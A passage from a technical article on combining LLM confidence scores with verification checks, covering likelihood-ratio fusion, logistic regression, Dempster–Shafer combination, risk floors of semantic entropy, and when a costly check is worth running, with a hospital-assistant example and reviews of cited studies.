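Bouchard and Chauhan use such an average to combine token probabilities, agreement among samples and the verdicts of a judge model. They choose the weights using graded answers, and report that the average typically beats its components. They also describe BSDetector, an earlier method by Chen and Mueller, which averages the agreement among samples with the model's verdict on its own answer. BSDetector is a borderline hybrid, because a model's check of its own answer is a borderline verification signal.

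For the bell-curve scores above, the best possible rule is a weighted sum. If both scores are rescaled to have the same spread, each one's ideal weight is proportional to the gap between its average for right answers and its average for wrong ones, so the strong score gets about twice the weight of the weak one. When thresholds are set to accept 1% of wrong answers, the share of right answers refused is about 9% with the ideal weights, about 12% with equal weights, and 17% with the strong score alone. When thresholds are set so that the two error rates are equal, that rate is 3.2% with the ideal weights, 3.9% with equal weights, and 5% with the strong score alone.

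Equal weights can therefore be a reasonable choice, but if the weak score is poor enough, they do worse than the strong score alone. If the weak score is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%, equal weights give an error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5% for the strong score alone and 4.2% for the ideal weights. Equal weights match the strong score when the weak score is wrong about 25% of the time.

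Rescaling also matters, because if one score runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100, an unscaled sum mostly follows the second. The same problem arises when both scores have the same nominal range but one hardly varies, as with stated confidences that are nearly always high.

Averaging pass/fail verdicts with equal weights can mislead an evaluator too. In the 5% and 20% example, answers that pass only the strong test and answers that pass only the weak test both score 0.5. Suppose half of the answers are right and the system answers half of the questions, choosing at random among the ties. Then 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% for the strong signal alone at the same coverage. AUROC still rises from 0.95 to 0.96, because the average ranks answers more accurately at the very top and bottom.

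### Multiplying likelihood ratios

If u and v are independent among right answers and also among wrong answers, the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two separate ones:

odds of being right = π/(1 − π) × Λ(u) × Λ(v).

Converting each score to a likelihood ratio puts the signals on a common scale, whatever their units. A useless signal has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the decision. The conversion requires an estimate of how each score is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, but those estimates can come from different sets of labelled answers.

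In biometrics, Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006) tested this rule on a large scale in *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, and their results bear on Daugman's warning. They compared eight rules on 15 pairs of face and fingerprint scores, at one false acceptance per 10,000 impostors. The product of likelihood ratios was consistently the most accurate, and logistic regression was close behind. Adding rescaled scores without weights gave inconsistent results, in part because a weaker score could reduce the accuracy of a stronger one. AND was usually among the better rules, which makes sense when so few false acceptances are allowed.

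OR did consistently badly, which is hard to explain. When it combined a fingerprint score with a face score, it did no better than the face score alone, which was much weaker than the fingerprint score. But OR accepts everyone the fingerprint score would accept at the same threshold, so it should have done at least nearly as well as the fingerprint score alone. Ulery and colleagues warn that such comparisons are comparisons of implementations, so OR's poor results may be due to how it was implemented.

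In a hybrid rule, multiplication most often goes wrong because the inputs are probabilities rather than likelihood ratios. A calibrated probability already contains the base rate. Suppose that 70% of the assistant's answers are right and that, for some answer, both signals give a probability of 0.70. Neither has told us anything, so the probability should stay at 0.70. Multiplying the two odds gives 7/3 × 7/3, or 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The assistant would accept the answer under its 0.8 threshold on the strength of two signals with no information. The correct method divides each signal's odds by the base odds before multiplying, so that the base rate enters only once:

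odds of being right = π/(1 − π) × [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [π/(1 − π)] × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [π/(1 − π)].

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 0.94, while multiplying the odds directly gives 0.97.

Dependent evidence causes a second kind of double counting. If v is an exact copy of u, multiplying their likelihood ratios squares the ratio. At a base rate of 50%, this raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.94. The answers stay in the same order, so the error doesn't affect an operator who sets the threshold using labelled answers, but one who relies on the probability itself will accept too many answers.

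With three or more signals, the order can change too. Suppose two scores computed from the same samples each give a ratio of 3, and a search of the reference gives 1/5. If the two scores are copies of each other, only one should count, so the correct ratio is 3/5, which is evidence against the answer, but multiplying all three ratios gives 9/5, which is evidence for it.

Mild dependence between scores often does little harm. Fellner and colleagues measured correlations of 0.17 to 0.47 between the scores of different fingers when the prints being compared came from the same person, and 0.04 to 0.20 when they came from different people. Modelling each finger separately and adding the results, as if the fingers were independent, gave almost the same error rates as modelling all the fingers jointly. Tao and Veldhuis found that thresholds chosen by assuming independence were sometimes better on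 new data than thresholds that allowed for dependence, because the more complex calculation overfitted the training scores. Where dependence is too strong to ignore, one can estimate the joint distribution of the scores. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008) does this and reports consistently high accuracy on three sets of biometric data.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression skips the separate distributions and estimates the log of the odds directly from labelled answers:

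log odds of being right = θ₀ + θ₁u + θ₂v.

A fitting procedure chooses the θs that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. If v mostly repeats u, the fit can give v a small weight, so this rule avoids the double counting that multiplication causes. The fit requires both scores for the same labelled answers, and the section on learning the combination covers how many labels it needs. When the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the rule has the same form as the best possible rule.

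The plain formula above is inaccurate when the evidence is not a linear function of the two scores. For example, a search might be very informative about high-confidence answers and uninformative about the rest. To allow for such cases, one can add a term for the product u·v, or powers of each score. Fellner and colleagues found that terms mixing several scores almost never made a significant difference in their fingerprint data.

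A search that finds no relevant passage can still be evidence about the answer. If searches come back empty for 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an empty result has a likelihood ratio (right to wrong) of 1/3. Scoring it as 0 would treat it as a contradiction of the answer, and scoring it as 0.5 would treat it as uninformative. Logistic regression can handle this with an extra term that is 1 when the search finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Fellner and colleagues did the same for a fingerprint program that sometimes returned −1, possibly meaning that it could not judge the prints.

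The base rate affects only the constant θ₀, as long as the scores keep the same distributions among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose someone fits the rule on questions where 70% of the answers are right and uses it on harder questions where only 50% are. Subtracting log(7/3) from θ₀ corrects for this, which lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.63 but doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Without the correction, the assistant would accept that answer under its 0.8 threshold even though it has a 37% chance of being wrong.

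### Dempster–Shafer combination

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source withhold judgement. Each source divides a total weight of 1 among "right", "wrong" and "don't know", which we can write as m(R), m(W) and m(?). Dempster's rule for combining two sources is

m(R) = [m₁(R)m₂(R) + m₁(R)m₂(?) + m₁(?)m₂(R)] / (1 − K),

where K = m₁(R)m₂(W) + m₁(W)m₂(R) is the weight on which the sources contradict each other. The formula for m(W) swaps R and W. To reach a decision, one usually splits the remaining "don't know" weight equally between the two outcomes.

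When a search finds nothing, the rule can assign all of the search's weight to "don't know", which leaves the other signal's weights unchanged. This amounts to assuming a likelihood ratio of 1, but an empty search may be informative. Someone also has to decide how much of each source's weight goes to "don't know", since the scores don't determine this.

Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, and putting some weight on "don't know" gives little protection against dependence when there are many sources. Suppose a source assigns 0.45 to right, 0.30 to wrong and 0.25 to "don't know". On its own, it gives a probability of 0.575 for right. Combining twenty such sources raises this to 0.99 and leaves almost no weight on "don't know". If the twenty sources are really one source repeated, the probability should still be 0.575.

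### A test with too many pieces of evidence

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applied several of these rules to predicting, from the facts of a case, whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gave every case an overall probability and also scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1. The rules then merged the paragraph scores, 20 to 25 in an average case. The study therefore combines many scores from the same model, rather than a model's confidence with a separate check. Saka is affiliated with JudicialMind, apparently a legal-AI company.

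The main comparison used 200 cases, half of them with violations. Fusing the paragraph scores did not improve the ranking of the cases. AUROC fell from 0.830 for Opus's overall probability to 0.816 after fusion, and from 0.851 to 0.783 for GPT-5.5, but the confidence intervals overlap, so these drops may be due to chance. Fusion harmed calibration much more clearly, raising the calibration error from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. A plain mean of the same paragraph scores had errors of 0.160 and 0.125, respectively.

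Saka blames the base rate. Violations made up 89.8% of the training cases, and the multiplication rule used this figure on a sample where they made up only 50%. One case with nine paragraphs shows the error. Opus scored the paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.79, and the Court found a violation, but the rule gave a probability of only 0.12. The rule had divided each paragraph's odds by the base odds of 8.8, which removed the base rate nine times, and had put it back only once. This correction is right for scores that already contain the base rate, but Opus was judging each paragraph on its facts, so there was no reason for its scores to include a rate of 89.8%. As a result, a score of 0.70 counted as evidence against a violation. The mismatch pushed the probability in this case away from the majority outcome, although Saka writes that it drags probabilities towards that outcome.

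Using a base rate of 50% would not have fixed the rule. The same nine scores would then give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation, because the rule treats nine paragraphs of one story as independent evidence. To allow for this, Saka also tried a damped version, which multiplies the logarithm of each likelihood ratio by 1/√K for K paragraphs. With nine paragraphs the factor is 1/3, and the probability is 0.69.

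Dependence probably explains much of the damage elsewhere too. On the full set of 1,000 cases, where the 89.8% base rate was about right, Saka had a simple word-frequency model score the paragraphs. Multiplication still produced a Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome) of 0.222, double the plain mean's 0.111. Dempster–Shafer combination did far worse at ranking these cases, with an AUROC of 0.541, and it was wrong in roughly three-quarters of the cases where it gave a verdict. These results are a good reason not to use it on long chains of related evidence, but they are much weaker evidence about combining two signals.

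Saka found a more favourable result when the system could pass uncertain cases to a person. For Opus at the 90% confidence setting, abstaining lowered the error rate by 0.31 with fusion and by 0.11 with the plain mean. For GPT-5.5, the reductions were 0.31 and 0.17. Averaged over settings, fusion roughly doubled the benefit of abstaining.

However, these reductions start from different error rates, and the systems decided different numbers of cases. At the same setting, Opus decided 21.5% of the cases with fused scores, and about 22% of those decisions were wrong, as calculated from the published rates. Using its overall probability instead, Opus decided 50.6% of the cases, with about 14% wrong. It therefore had lower coverage and higher selective risk after fusion. AURC was also worse with fusion, at 0.236 compared with 0.207 without it.

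Fusion looked better at the strictest settings, where it could decide 14% of the cases at 90% accuracy, compared with 5% for Opus's overall probability. But those are just 28 and 10 cases, and Saka recalibrated the scores on the same cases used to draw the curves. With the word-frequency model as the reader, abstaining produced a larger reduction for the plain mean (0.35) than for fusion (0.10). Saka dismisses that advantage as an artefact of poor calibration, but the same objection applies to the advantage of the fused scores from Opus and GPT-5.5, whose calibration was the worst in the main comparison.

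## When a second signal adds information

A check can be fairly accurate on its own and still add no information beyond the hospital assistant's confidence. Suppose the assistant gives 500 answers with high confidence, of which 450 are right, and 500 with low confidence, of which 250 are right. The check passes 90% of the high-confidence answers and 30% of the low-confidence ones, perhaps because the judging model is swayed by the fluent wording that accompanies high confidence. Within each group, it passes right and wrong answers equally often. Over all 1,000 answers, it passes 69% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so it looks informative. But once the assistant's confidence is known, a pass doesn't change the probability that an answer is right, which stays at 90% for high-confidence answers and 50% for low-confidence ones.

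A second signal helps only if it separates right from wrong among answers with the same first score. In symbols, P(right | u, v) must differ from P(right | u) for some answers. In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013) studied the same problem for medical risk models. They proved that "no improvement in performance" is equivalent to a new test adding nothing once the old predictors are known. Kerr's course slides (2023) list several versions of "no improvement" that the proof covers, including equal AUROC. With an ideal combiner, then, any information that v adds to u, however little, raises AUROC. To find out whether v adds any, one has to compare u alone with u and v together, as *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* points out, rather than compare u with v.

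However, a higher AUROC may not change what the assistant does. The hospital accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.8 of being right, or odds of 4. Suppose that at every confidence level the check passes 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. The assistant still accepts an answer at 0.95 if it fails the check, because its probability only drops to 0.86. An answer at 0.70 rises to 0.75 if it passes, which is still too low to accept. The check can change the decision only for answers that start between about 0.76 and 0.92. If few answers fall in that range, the check improves the ranking of answers but changes almost none of the decisions.

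When coverage is fixed, reordering the accepted answers among themselves does not affect selective risk. To lower that risk, the second signal has to replace wrong answers in the accepted set with right ones.

### Two scores that follow bell curves

How much a second score can add depends on how good it is and how strongly it correlates with the first. There is an exact formula for this when the scores follow the normal distribution, the bell curve of the previous section. The formula uses u and v rescaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and also among wrong ones. Let d₁ be the distance between u's average for right answers and its average for wrong ones, and let d₂ be the corresponding distance for v. Let ρ be the *within-class correlation*, the correlation of u and v among right answers, assuming it is the same among wrong ones.

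If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the difference between their u scores has a mean of d₁ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC of u is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d₁/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is 0.856 when d₁ is 1.5 and 0.760 when d₁ is 1.0.

To see what v adds, we subtract the part that u already predicts. Within each class, an answer one unit above average on u is, on average, ρ units above average on v, so the remainder, v − ρu, is uncorrelated with u. The remainder's averages for right and wrong answers differ by d₂ − ρd₁, and its standard deviation within each class is √(1 − ρ²), so its separation is (d₂ − ρd₁)/√(1 − ρ²). This is the separation on v between right and wrong answers that have the same u.

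Uncorrelated normal scores are independent, and when we weight independent scores ideally, their squared separations add up. The squared separation of the best combination is therefore

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)²/(1 − ρ²) = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²),

and its AUROC is Φ(D/√2). Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, give the general version for any number of scores. In one of their simulations, fifteen medical markers together have an ideal AUROC of 0.841. A sixteenth, independent marker with a separation of 0.6, which would have an AUROC of only 0.66 by itself, raises this to 0.861.

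The best combination is a weighted sum of u and v, with weights in the ratio (d₁ − ρd₂) to (d₂ − ρd₁). The table uses d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = 1.0, which gives u alone an AUROC of 0.856.

| Within-class correlation ρ | Best weight on v per unit of weight on u | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.81 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.872 | 0.864 |
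| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.834 |
| 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.861 | 0.824 |
| 0.9 | −0.58 | 0.886 | 0.818 |

At ρ = 0, adding the second score, v, raises AUROC from 0.856 to 0.899. Most of that gain is gone at ρ = 0.3, and all of it is gone at ρ = d₂/d₁ = 2/3. At that correlation, v alone still has an AUROC of 0.760, but right and wrong answers with the same u have the same average v.

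With equal weights, adding the check helps over a narrower range of correlations. The plain sum has separation (d₁ + d₂)/√(2 + 2ρ), which is above 1.5 only while ρ is below about 0.39. At higher correlations, an operator who averages the two scores would do better to drop the check.

Above ρ = 2/3, the gain returns, but with a negative weight on v. Two scores this strongly correlated share most of their noise, so subtracting some of v removes noise from u. At a given confidence, a positive check result then counts against an answer. A negative weight is risky because it helps only if the correlation stays high. Weights set for ρ = 0.9 give an AUROC of 0.77 if the correlation is only 0.5 on new questions, compared with 0.856 for u alone.

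According to slides from SISCR (2017), a biostatistics course, a marker with no predictive value by itself can still improve prediction when combined with another. In the formula, adding a score with d₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.6 raises AUROC from 0.856 to 0.908, more than adding an independent score with a separation of 1.0. Answer length could be such a marker. Even if right and wrong answers are equally long on average, correcting for length makes the total probability a better signal.

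Two informative scores predict better together when they are negatively correlated within each class than when they are uncorrelated. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) prove this for normal data in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, and also show that zero correlation is often worse than nonzero correlation. A confidence score and a verification check might be negatively correlated if confident wrong answers tend to be more specific than hesitant ones, and so easier for a search to contradict.

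The effect is similar in size in more realistic data. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* simulates adding new markers to a heart-disease risk model, based on data from 8,491 people. Markers positively correlated with the existing risk factors raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.024, uncorrelated ones by 0.003 to 0.051, and negatively correlated ones by 0.026 to 0.101.

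*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* seems to contradict this. In its simulation, raising the correlation between two predictors from −0.2 to 0.4 increased AUROC from 0.64 to 0.68. But the simulation fixed each predictor's weight in the combined model and let its standalone performance vary. With fixed positive weights, a higher correlation makes each predictor better on its own, because each also picks up some of the other's effect. Someone choosing a check for an existing system knows roughly how good the check is alone, so the formula above, with d₁ and d₂ fixed, is the relevant one.

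The formula also assumes that ρ is the same for right and wrong answers. If the two scores move together among right answers but not among wrong ones, a large gap between them suggests the answer may be wrong, whichever score is higher. A weighted sum can't use the size of that gap, but a more flexible combiner can. In *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, Bansal and Pepe (2011) found that looking for markers that are highly correlated with an existing one in only one class can be worthwhile, but requires studies with many subjects.

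All of these calculations need the correlation within each class, right answers or wrong answers, rather than the correlation over all answers. Two good signals are both higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they are correlated overall even if they are independent within each class. With d₁ = 1.5, d₂ = 1.0 and half of the answers right, two such signals have an overall correlation of 0.27. The overall correlation is 0.75 at the point where v adds nothing.

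### The risk floor

*Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (Su and Liu, 1993) shows that in the bell-curve case, the same weighted sum is best at every threshold. Real uncertainty signals often have many tied scores at the confident end, where a second signal can make a much larger difference than its effect on AUROC suggests.

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers tie at zero entropy and 40 of those 400 are wrong. A threshold on entropy can accept all 400 or none of them. Accepting a random half would halve the coverage but leave the expected risk at 10%. If answers with higher entropy are wrong more often, as one would expect, no threshold on entropy gets selective risk below 10%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) calls this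 a risk floor. Drawing more samples breaks some of the ties, but not those where the model gives the same answer every time.

Suppose an added check passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones in this group. It keeps 324 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the risk falls to 2.4% at 33% coverage. Of the 68 answers it removes, 36 are right. A hospital that tolerates at most 5% errors could not use entropy alone, but it could use entropy with this check.

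AUROC is a poor indicator of this problem. Suppose the other 600 answers fall into two groups of 300, with 45 wrong answers in the lower-entropy group and 215 in the higher-entropy group. Entropy then has a respectable AUROC of 0.81, but the risk never falls below 10%.

The check's pass rates have to hold among these 400 answers in particular. Ding's small sample, in which two models often chose the same wrong option, suggests they may not. A second model might pass 20% of wrong answers overall but 80% of those the first model gives consistently. It would then pass 32 of the 40 errors, and the risk would fall only from 10% to 9%.

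### Entropy combined with a trained probe

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a second signal can lower the floor. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten so that the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one). Each model answered each question once at a low temperature (a setting that makes its output less random) and then ten more times at a higher temperature. The researchers computed semantic entropy from those ten answers. Another language model graded the answers against the reference.

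The second signal was a probe on the model's activations, trained on these grades. By the definitions used here, the probe is an uncertainty signal, so the combination is not a hybrid rule. The probe reads the activations at the last token before the answer begins, so it can learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. But the grades it was trained on are outside information, which lets it separate answers with the same entropy.

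Logistic regression combined the two scores, with 70% of the questions used for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each score and of the combination.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
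| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
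| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Combining the signals helped most clearly for Qwen on TriviaQA. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, but the probe's risk scores for these answers varied widely and were higher for many of the wrong ones. The combination scored 0.910, compared with 0.888 for the probe alone and 0.844 for entropy alone.

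But the combination beat the better of its two parts in only 5 of the 12 cases. In the other 7, semantic entropy alone had the higher AUROC. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC slightly on TriviaQA and lowered it slightly on the other two datasets. Phillips and colleagues report more consistent improvements, but these come largely from adding the probe to two weaker scores, the average token likelihood and a separate probe that predicts entropy. With about 150 test questions per case, many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

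Excess AURC is a better measure than AUROC of what the probe was meant to fix. Phillips and colleagues report it as the area between a method's risk–coverage curve and the curve for the best possible ordering of answers. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AURC gives more weight to errors among the most confident answers, which is where the ties in entropy occur. The combination had better excess AURC than either signal alone in 6 of the 12 cases.

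On the same question set, Ministral had a risk floor with entropy-based scores alone. Its selective risk didn't fall below 15% except at trivial coverage, while scores that included the probe got below it. Phillips and colleagues then chose thresholds to meet target risks from 5% to 30% and measured the average gap between the target and the risk on the test questions. For Ministral on BioASQ, the probe reduced this gap from 0.187 to 0.070 for token likelihood, but only from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the gap much more for Gemma on TriviaQA, from 0.215 to 0.057, but increased it for Qwen on BioASQ, from 0.197 to 0.389. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone got the risk below 15% at useful coverage, so there was little for the probe to fix.

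Phillips and colleagues point out that MedicalQA is the exception. Ministral's AUROC dropped from 0.772 with entropy alone to 0.628 with the probe added, and its excess AURC rose from 0.161 to 0.271. Gemma's ranking improved on both measures, but its combined score seems to have accepted no answers at any target risk. The researchers suggest that it is harder to calibrate a probe for a model that is right only about a fifth of the time.

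That may explain why the probe is weak, but not why it did harm, because an ideal combiner would have given a useless probe no weight. The training procedure is a more likely cause. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combiner on the same answers as the probe. A probe usually looks more accurate on answers it was trained on, so the combiner probably gave it too much weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias but call it mild.

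They also cite the moderate correlations between the two scores on TriviaQA as a sign that the scores are complementary. The rank correlations are 0.51 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.50 for Ministral, measured over all answers rather than separately for correct and incorrect ones. If Llama's scores were normally distributed within each of these two classes, its AUROCs and accuracy would imply an overall correlation of about 0.32 even if the scores were independent within each class. A correlation of 0.51 would correspond to roughly 0.3 within each class, and an ideal combination would then have an AUROC of about 0.91. The actual combination had an AUROC of 0.863, lower than entropy alone. The estimate is rough because entropy has many ties and is far from normally distributed, but it suggests that the probe had information to add for Llama and that the combiner failed to use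 it.

### Confident errors and a second model

A risk floor comes from consistent errors, so one can test a second signal on those errors alone. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They measured how well different signals separate such errors from right answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little, while self-consistent errors by definition do not.

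Tan and colleagues built a hybrid rule from a probe on the answering model and a probe on a second model, which provides a separate check by reading the question and the first model's answer. The combined score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on validation data. When they trained and tested the probes on the same kind of question, adding the second probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08.

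Those gains are relative to the answering model's own probe, which had an AUROC of 0.825 on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. For these errors, Tan and colleagues also report how well the second model does alone.

| Second model | Weight on second model | AUROC, second model alone | AUROC, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
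| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The two small models were equally good alone, but the Llama model, which came from a different family, added about twice as much as the Qwen model. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these gains correspond to within-class correlations of about 0.6 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. The differences are small and come from a single case, but they match the direction the formula predicts.

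With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best weight on the answering model's probe was zero, so the combined score was just the second model's score. It was much better than the probe alone, but the uncertainty signal from the probe added nothing, and an operator could have dropped it.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the condition more directly by looking at answers with similar first scores. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. The first score was the spread in meaning among a model's own samples. The second was how much more similar a model's answers were to each other than to other models' answers. They pooled the tasks and split the answers into thirds by spread. In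 the most consistent third, the second score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and this difference was also clear among the most consistent 5% of answers. The difference shrank as the spread increased.

The pool mixes tasks on which the models are nearly always right with one on which they are right about a quarter of the time, so the gap may partly reflect differences between tasks. But the researchers also found that adding the two scores helped within tasks. With ten sampled answers per question for each method, the sum had a lower AURC than the spread alone on all ten tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, AURC fell from 0.304 to 0.206.

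This sum measures how much a model's answers disagree with those of the other models. Let S be the average similarity among the model's own answers and C their average similarity to the other models' answers. The spread is 1 − S and the gap is S − C, so the model's own consistency cancels out and the sum is 1 − C. The result is good evidence that ten answers from several models are more useful than ten from one, but it does not show that merging the two signals beats disagreement between models alone, because the two scores are the same quantity.

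Other models also have to be right on the same questions for disagreement to be informative. Across tasks, disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones better when the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 with their overlap), and worse when each model could answer questions that the others couldn't. For example, if the assistant is the only model that can give a particular dose correctly, the others will disagree with its correct answer. Disagreement was also a poor signal on summarization, where many different answers are acceptable.

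## When a check is worth its cost

The combining rules so far used both scores for every answer. But the hospital assistant computes its confidence first and can skip the search of the medicines reference when the result is unlikely to change its decision. We therefore need to work out at which confidence levels a search is worthwhile.

### Accept, check or refuse

As before, a wrong answer costs L = 10, a refusal costs r = 2 and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose a search costs 0.5 and passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the confidence. The assistant shows the answer if it passes and refuses if it fails. When the answer has probability p of being right, the expected losses are

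- accept: 10(1 − p)
- refuse: 2
- check: 0.5 + p × 0.1 × 2 + (1 − p)(0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 4.1 − 3.4p

In the last line, the second term covers right answers that fail the check. The third covers wrong answers, of which a fifth pass and the rest become refusals.

| p | Accept | Refuse | Check | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | refuse |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.72 | check |
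| 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.38 | check |
| 0.85 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.21 | check |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.87 | accept |

Checking has the same expected loss as refusing at p = 0.62, and the same expected loss as accepting at p = 0.89. So the assistant should refuse when p is below 0.62, check when it is between 0.62 and 0.89, and accept when it is above 0.89.

For the ten answers in the first section's table, this means accepting the first three, checking the next four and refusing the last three. Based on the stated confidences, the expected loss is 13.1, compared with 14.5 for the best rule without checks. Checking all ten would give 15.3, which is worse than checking none, even if the assistant made the best use of every result.

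The check is most useful at p = 0.8, where accepting and refusing are equally good. Leaving out its price, checking has an expected loss of 0.88 there, so the check is worth 2 − 0.88 = 1.12. It is worth less at any other p, so at a price above 1.12 the assistant should never use it. At a price of 1, the range for checking shrinks to between 0.76 and 0.82. The general formula for the highest worthwhile price is

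r × (1 − r/L) × (pass rate of right answers − pass rate of wrong answers).

A perfect check would be worth at most 1.6. Under the formula, checks are also worth less when the penalty for refusing is small. If referring an answer to the pharmacist carried a penalty of only 0.5, the search would be worth at most 0.33, and the assistant should send every doubtful answer to the pharmacist instead.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study the case where the expensive check is always right. They prove that if the cheap check's score is calibrated, some rule with two thresholds is optimal. Their losses differ slightly, since they assign no loss to rejecting a wrong answer, but the rule still takes whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected loss at each score. With the hospital's losses, a perfect check that adds a loss of 0.5 would be worth using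 from p = 0.25 to p = 0.94.

Kiyani and colleagues also point out that a calibrated score saves checks only if it is also sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. Suppose 80% of the assistant's answers are right. If every answer has p = 0.8, the assistant checks them all, at an expected loss of 1.38 each. If half have p = 1 and half have p = 0.6, it accepts the first half and refuses the second without checking any, and the average loss is 1.00.

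### When confidence alone can decide

The two thresholds assume that the check is equally reliable on every question. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) examine what happens without a similar assumption. They study cascades, in which a cheap model goes first and a rule decides whether to call a more expensive model, whose answer then replaces the first one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two models are right on a given question, the best rule is to defer when

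q₂ − q₁ > c,

where c is the cost of the second model, measured in errors. If a call costs 0.5 and an error costs 10, the second model must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 0.05.

Most cascades use only q₁, or an estimate of it, and defer when it is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this gives the best possible trade-off if q₁ and q₁ − q₂ rank questions in the same order. They do, for example, if the second model is equally likely to be right on every question.

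A confidence threshold can fail if the second model is a specialist. Suppose the assistant has a 0.7 chance of being right about an adult dose and a 0.5 chance of being right about a child's dose. A second model, trained mostly on adult medicine, has chances of 0.95 and 0.4. The threshold defers the child's dose first, which lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.4. Deferring the adult dose would have raised the chance for that dose from 0.7 to 0.95.

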